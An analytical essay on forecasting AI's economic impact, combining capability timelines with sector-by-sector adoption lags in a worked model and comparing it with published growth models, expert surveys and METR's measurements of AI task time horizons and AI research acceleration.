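The two camps published a joint statement in Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, as well as the best humans but faster and more cheaply. Until then, they say, industries will hand over tasks gradually as they gain confidence in AI and build the systems around it. If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within ten years, both sides expect the old pattern of gradual adoption to end.

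Much of the dispute over how quickly AI will spread is therefore about how its capabilities will develop. The AI Futures Project thinks that laboratories can reach strong AGI by automating their own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that strong AGI will require long experience in the real world, so the slow spread of AI would also slow its development. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

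Part of the statement soon looked outdated. It describes AI before strong AGI as unable to work alone for long periods, but three months later Karpathy described agents that could complete large, long programming tasks.

By the time of the statement, the AI Futures Project had pushed back its forecasts for strong AGI. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, three of its writers gave median dates of 2028, 2031 and 2031. By November, their medians were 2030, 2035 and 2033, respectively.

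Narayanan and Kapoor have moved a little in the other direction. In September 2025 they completely rejected the claim that people were adopting AI at an unprecedented speed, but by June 2026 they accepted that adoption in software had been exceptionally fast. They also cite a finding by Federal Reserve economists that employment of software engineers was growing about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. They still expect no mass layoffs, and now base their case more on human decisions and accountability than on how quickly people adopt AI.

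In February 2026, Amodei guessed that Anthropic's tenfold yearly revenue growth would start to level off during the year, but this turned out to be too cautious. Revenue grew nearly 13-fold a year between the last quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2026. So customers' spending on AI has grown faster than even one of its main sellers expected, though spending can rise long before productivity does.

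Narayanan and Kapoor say their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI can improve itself repeatedly without human help. They add that if the thesis is wrong, it will probably be entirely wrong, rather than off by a few years.

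## How lags change forecasts of AI's economic impact

Two forecasters can agree on the year in which AI will be able to do a job and still disagree by decades about when the economy will benefit. A forecast has to combine the date of the capability with a separate delay for each sector:

impact(t) = sum over all sectors of weight × share(t - T)

T is the capability date, the year in which AI can first do the work in question. A sector's weight is the fraction of AI's eventual economic effect that comes from that sector, so the weights add up to 1. Share(t - T) is the sector's uptake t - T years after the capability date, as a fraction of its eventual level. It follows the logistic curve, with a different midpoint and growth rate for each sector. An impact of 0.4 means that the economy has received 40% of AI's eventual effect.

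### Three sectors over 20 years

The inputs in this example are assumptions for illustration:

| Sector | Weight | Years to half of eventual use | Growth rate r | Years from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and office work | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| Medicine | 0.2 | 12 | 0.4 | 11 |
| Infrastructure | 0.3 | 25 | 0.2 | 22 |

The curves are loosely based on past cases, and the weights are guesses. The software curve uses the growth rate of AI notices on Steam. The medicine curve reaches 20% of eventual use after 8.5 years, close to the median time from a drug's first human test to approval. This is probably too fast, since patients get most drugs only after approval. The infrastructure curve reaches 20% after 18 years, as German solar power did after its first commercial supply to the grid.

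| Years after the capability date | Software | Medicine | Infrastructure | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 6% | 2% | 38% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 31% | 5% | 57% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 27% | 77% |

After five years, nearly all of the effect comes from software. After 20 years, infrastructure accounts for 22 of the 23 percentage points still missing.

Suppose AI will eventually make output 20% higher than it would otherwise be. In this example, it adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth in the first five years, 0.7 in the next five, and less than 0.4 in the ten after that. Extrapolating from the first five years would suggest that AI raises output by about a third after 20 years, but in the model the increase is only 15%. Early growth is a poor guide here because it comes from the sector that adopts fastest, which soon has little left to adopt.

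The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, with years counted from today. Halving the lags moves every sector through its whole curve in half the time, so the economy reaches in 5 years the point it would otherwise reach in 10.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives today | 38% | 57% | 77% |
| Capability arrives today, all lags halved | 57% | 77% | 99% |
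| Capability arrives in 5 years | 1% | 38% | 69% |
| Equal chances that it arrives today, in 5 years or in 15 years | 13% | 32% | 61% |

The last row averages three possible futures. A forecaster who used only the middle date would expect almost no effect after five years and miss a one-in-three chance that the economy already has 38% of the effect. They would also be too optimistic about later years, because the capability might not arrive for 15 years. The average can mislead too, because none of the three futures gives 13% after five years. They give 38%, 1% and nothing.

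Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be capable enough to start rapid economic change. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance that a system able to fully automate AI research arrives in 2027 at a little under 50%. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines better than people at every task is 2047. The first milestone would probably come well before the second, but forecasters have used both as the starting point for rapid economic change. The survey's median was also 13 years earlier than it had been a year before.

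### When sectors need each other

Adding up the sectors assumes that each one's gains are useful by themselves, which is often false. An AI system could design a new power grid in a day, but nobody would get more electricity until workers had built it.

In the extreme case, customers need the three sectors' outputs in fixed proportions and workers cannot move between sectors. Infrastructure, the slowest sector, then limits the whole economy to the same share of the full effect that infrastructure itself has reached: 2% after 5 years, 5% after 10 and 27% after 20. Halving the lag in infrastructure alone would raise the ten-year figure from 5% to 27%, but halving the lag in software would change none of these figures.

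Workers usually can move, at least over several years. If software companies need fewer people, some can retrain and help to build the grid. With fixed proportions and free movement of workers, total output relative to its starting level is

output = 1 / (sum over all sectors of weight / productivity)

Here each sector's weight is its original share of workers, and productivity starts at 1 in every sector. If full use of AI doubles productivity in each, then after ten years productivity is about 2 in software, 1.31 in medicine and 1.05 in infrastructure. Output is then 1 / (0.5/2 + 0.2/1.31 + 0.3/1.05), or about 1.45, which is 45% of the eventual gain.

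| How the sectors combine | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains add up | 38% | 57% | 77% |
| Needed together, workers move, AI doubles productivity | 29% | 45% | 70% |
| Needed together, workers move, AI raises productivity tenfold | 13% | 24% | 59% |
| Needed together, workers cannot move | 2% | 5% | 27% |

More powerful AI makes the bottleneck tighter. If AI eventually raises productivity tenfold, only 24% of the gain has arrived after ten years, although output has more than tripled. By then two-thirds of workers are in infrastructure, up from 30% at the start. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who showed that the sectors that improve least take up a growing share of an economy's costs and labour.

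Real economies fall between these cases because people find substitutes, as xAI did when it used gas turbines instead of waiting for grid power.

### How published models treat delay

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how quickly AI would go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to do all of them. His best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with the quality of the algorithms. According to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he estimated that the transition would take about three years and that AI would be far better than people within another year. Effective compute would have to grow more than 20-fold a year to increase 10,000-fold in three years.

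Davidson's model assumes no lag between developing AI and using it. On that assumption, the doubling time of world output falls from about 21 years, a decade before full automation, to about eight months in the final year. With the lags in the worked example, AI could be able to do every cognitive task before output growth had sped up much. His three-year estimate is therefore better evidence about when AI will have that ability than about economic growth.

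A newer growth model from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy now calls itself, includes a delay that comes from prices. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person, and machines become cheaper over time, so some tasks wait longer than others. Once machines can produce more machines, the stock of them grows at a yearly rate of

s × q - d

where s is the share of output that the economy invests in new machines, q is the yearly output of a dollar's worth of machines, and d is the rate at which machines wear out. If q is 0.5, s is 40% and d is 5%, the stock grows by 15% a year and doubles in about five years. Shortages of land, energy or materials could slow it down.

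Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model in which the delay comes mainly from construction. Expanding the stock of chips or other equipment costs disproportionately more the faster companies do it, so even a planner who knew exactly how good AI would become would spread the investment over time. Tasks also complement each other, so the work AI can't yet do limits the gains from the work it can. Users choose how steep the construction costs are and how much more computing power full automation requires. Growth depends on those choices, and so does the timing of automation, which can arrive abruptly or take many decades. Epoch AI notes that models of this type often predict that growth levels off after full automation.

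*GATE* leaves out several of the slowest steps. It has no rules that reserve work for people, such as judging court cases, and no retraining period. Workers who lose a task to AI either move to another immediately or leave the labour force for good. These omissions make changes happen too fast in the model. AI in the model also does not speed up research outside AI itself, which makes changes happen too slowly. It is hard to tell from the model alone which error is larger.

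Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a simpler example of how a lag delays a forecast date. OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if it started with about $15 billion worth of computing equipment and expanded it 2.2-fold a year. But Epoch AI estimates that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between starting a project and using it. Companies also wait to see a return before they invest again, and together these delays move the date to around 2035.

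The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three numbers: the share of tasks exposed to AI (about 20%), the share of those that firms will find profitable to automate within ten years (23%), and the cost saving on each automated task (about 14%). This gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year.

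Acemoglu accounts for delay by assuming that firms will automate only 23% of exposed tasks within the decade. He took that figure from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision systems that firms had to build for a particular task. A chatbot that already does many tasks costs much less to introduce, so 23% is probably too low for chatbots. Yet if firms automated every exposed task within the decade, his estimate of the productivity gain would rise only to about 2.9%. Most of the difference between his forecast and Davidson's comes from his assumptions about how much AI can do and how much it saves, which are based on the AI of 2023.

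Expert forecasts are also closer to Acemoglu's than to Davidson's. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but American economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the 2.0% that official and private forecasters typically project for the medium term. Growing half a percentage point faster each year makes output about 2.5% higher after five years, a third of the rise in the worked example.

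The survey doesn't give a lag. People who expect much better AI but only slightly faster growth might believe that adoption takes a long time or that AI's eventual effect is small, and the median fits either view. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results, reports that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress, in which they thought growth could rise a great deal. A median leaves out most of such a scenario's effect. The survey also came out in March 2026, before several of the findings that led forecasters to bring their dates forward in November.

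### A moving target

All the calculations in the worked example assume that AI stays the same while people adopt it, but in practice a firm that waits two years to adopt it gets a different product.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures this change with the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an AI agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert needs. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours for public models.

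growth over a delay = 2^(months of delay / doubling time in months)

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about 100-fold during a two-year delay. A firm that adopted AI in late 2028 would then start with a system that could do tasks that take a person about 2,700 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. This result is very sensitive to the doubling time. METR (2026) put it at about 7 months for 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the horizon would grow only 11-fold in two years, to about seven weeks of full-time work.

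Rapid improvement can make the economic effects of AI arrive close together. If one system appears this year and takes ten years to spread, and a much better one appears five years later but takes only five because it needs less training and supervision, both reach wide use in the same year. The effects of five years of technical progress then reach the economy at once. Today's AI could therefore spread slowly and sudden change could still follow.

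There are several reasons not to extend the trend far. Few people have time to do very long tasks for a test, and in January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with different assumptions about those human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. Over two years, a 10% change in the doubling time would turn the 100-fold growth into 67-fold or 170-fold growth, depending on the direction of the change.

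The tasks are also easier to check than most work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models given real tasks from Epoch AI's own work met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

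Records from inside AI companies also show shorter horizons than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark trends imply horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33-fold and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, performance on real work would trail the benchmark by only about 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer every year.

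OpenAI's own figures are consistent with both views. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents did on tasks half as long, which suggests that the length of task they could complete at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. METR's trend implies almost a fourfold increase over that time.

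Even if the trend holds, a horizon 100 times as long won't make a firm 100 times as productive, because the steps AI doesn't do still take time.

### Effects that need few users

AI's effect on economy-wide growth depends on adoption by millions of firms and workers, so the lags in the worked example apply directly. Some other effects of AI need only a few users, so forecasters should leave out most of the adoption lag when estimating when those effects will happen.

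AI research is the clearest case, because a laboratory can use a new model before any customer does. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and concluded that, by October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI. On those figures, Anthropic would have been improving its AI only about 1.2 times as fast as a year earlier without that help.

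The evidence behind the 80% is hard for outsiders to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that what METR saw often had several plausible interpretations. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, by contrast, ruled out extra computing power as the cause.

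Adoption inside AI laboratories is uneven as well. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices customers pay, while the top 10% of users each used at least $23,000 worth. Agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one. People still do much of the work, so even a laboratory takes some time to get the full benefit of a capability it already has.

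In the forecasting formula, faster research brings the capability date forward without changing the sectors' lags. If a capability was six years away at the old pace, a laboratory working twice as fast reaches it in three. Use in infrastructure still takes another 18 years to reach 20% of its eventual level. Faster research shortens the total wait by a much larger proportion in software, because most of that wait was for the capability itself.

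Misuse can also come early. Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI had 700 million weekly users. If one in a million of them wanted to use it for a serious crime, that would be 700 people, and they wouldn't need to get a regulator's approval or reorganise a workforce. A criminal who wants to break into computers needs one capable model, while defenders have to repair the software on many machines. The usual adoption lag therefore favours the attacker unless defenders get the model first, as some did with Claude Mythos Preview. Crimes that require laboratory work or rare materials would still take longer, however good the AI was.

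National output is a poor warning sign for effects like these, since it could look normal while a few laboratories or criminals were using very powerful systems. Epoch AI adds that measured growth could fall in a fully automated economy. One reason is that statisticians weight goods by their prices, so goods that AI made almost free would have little weight. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments base safety and security measures on what AI can do, but say they can adjust workforce policy when they see effects in the labour market.
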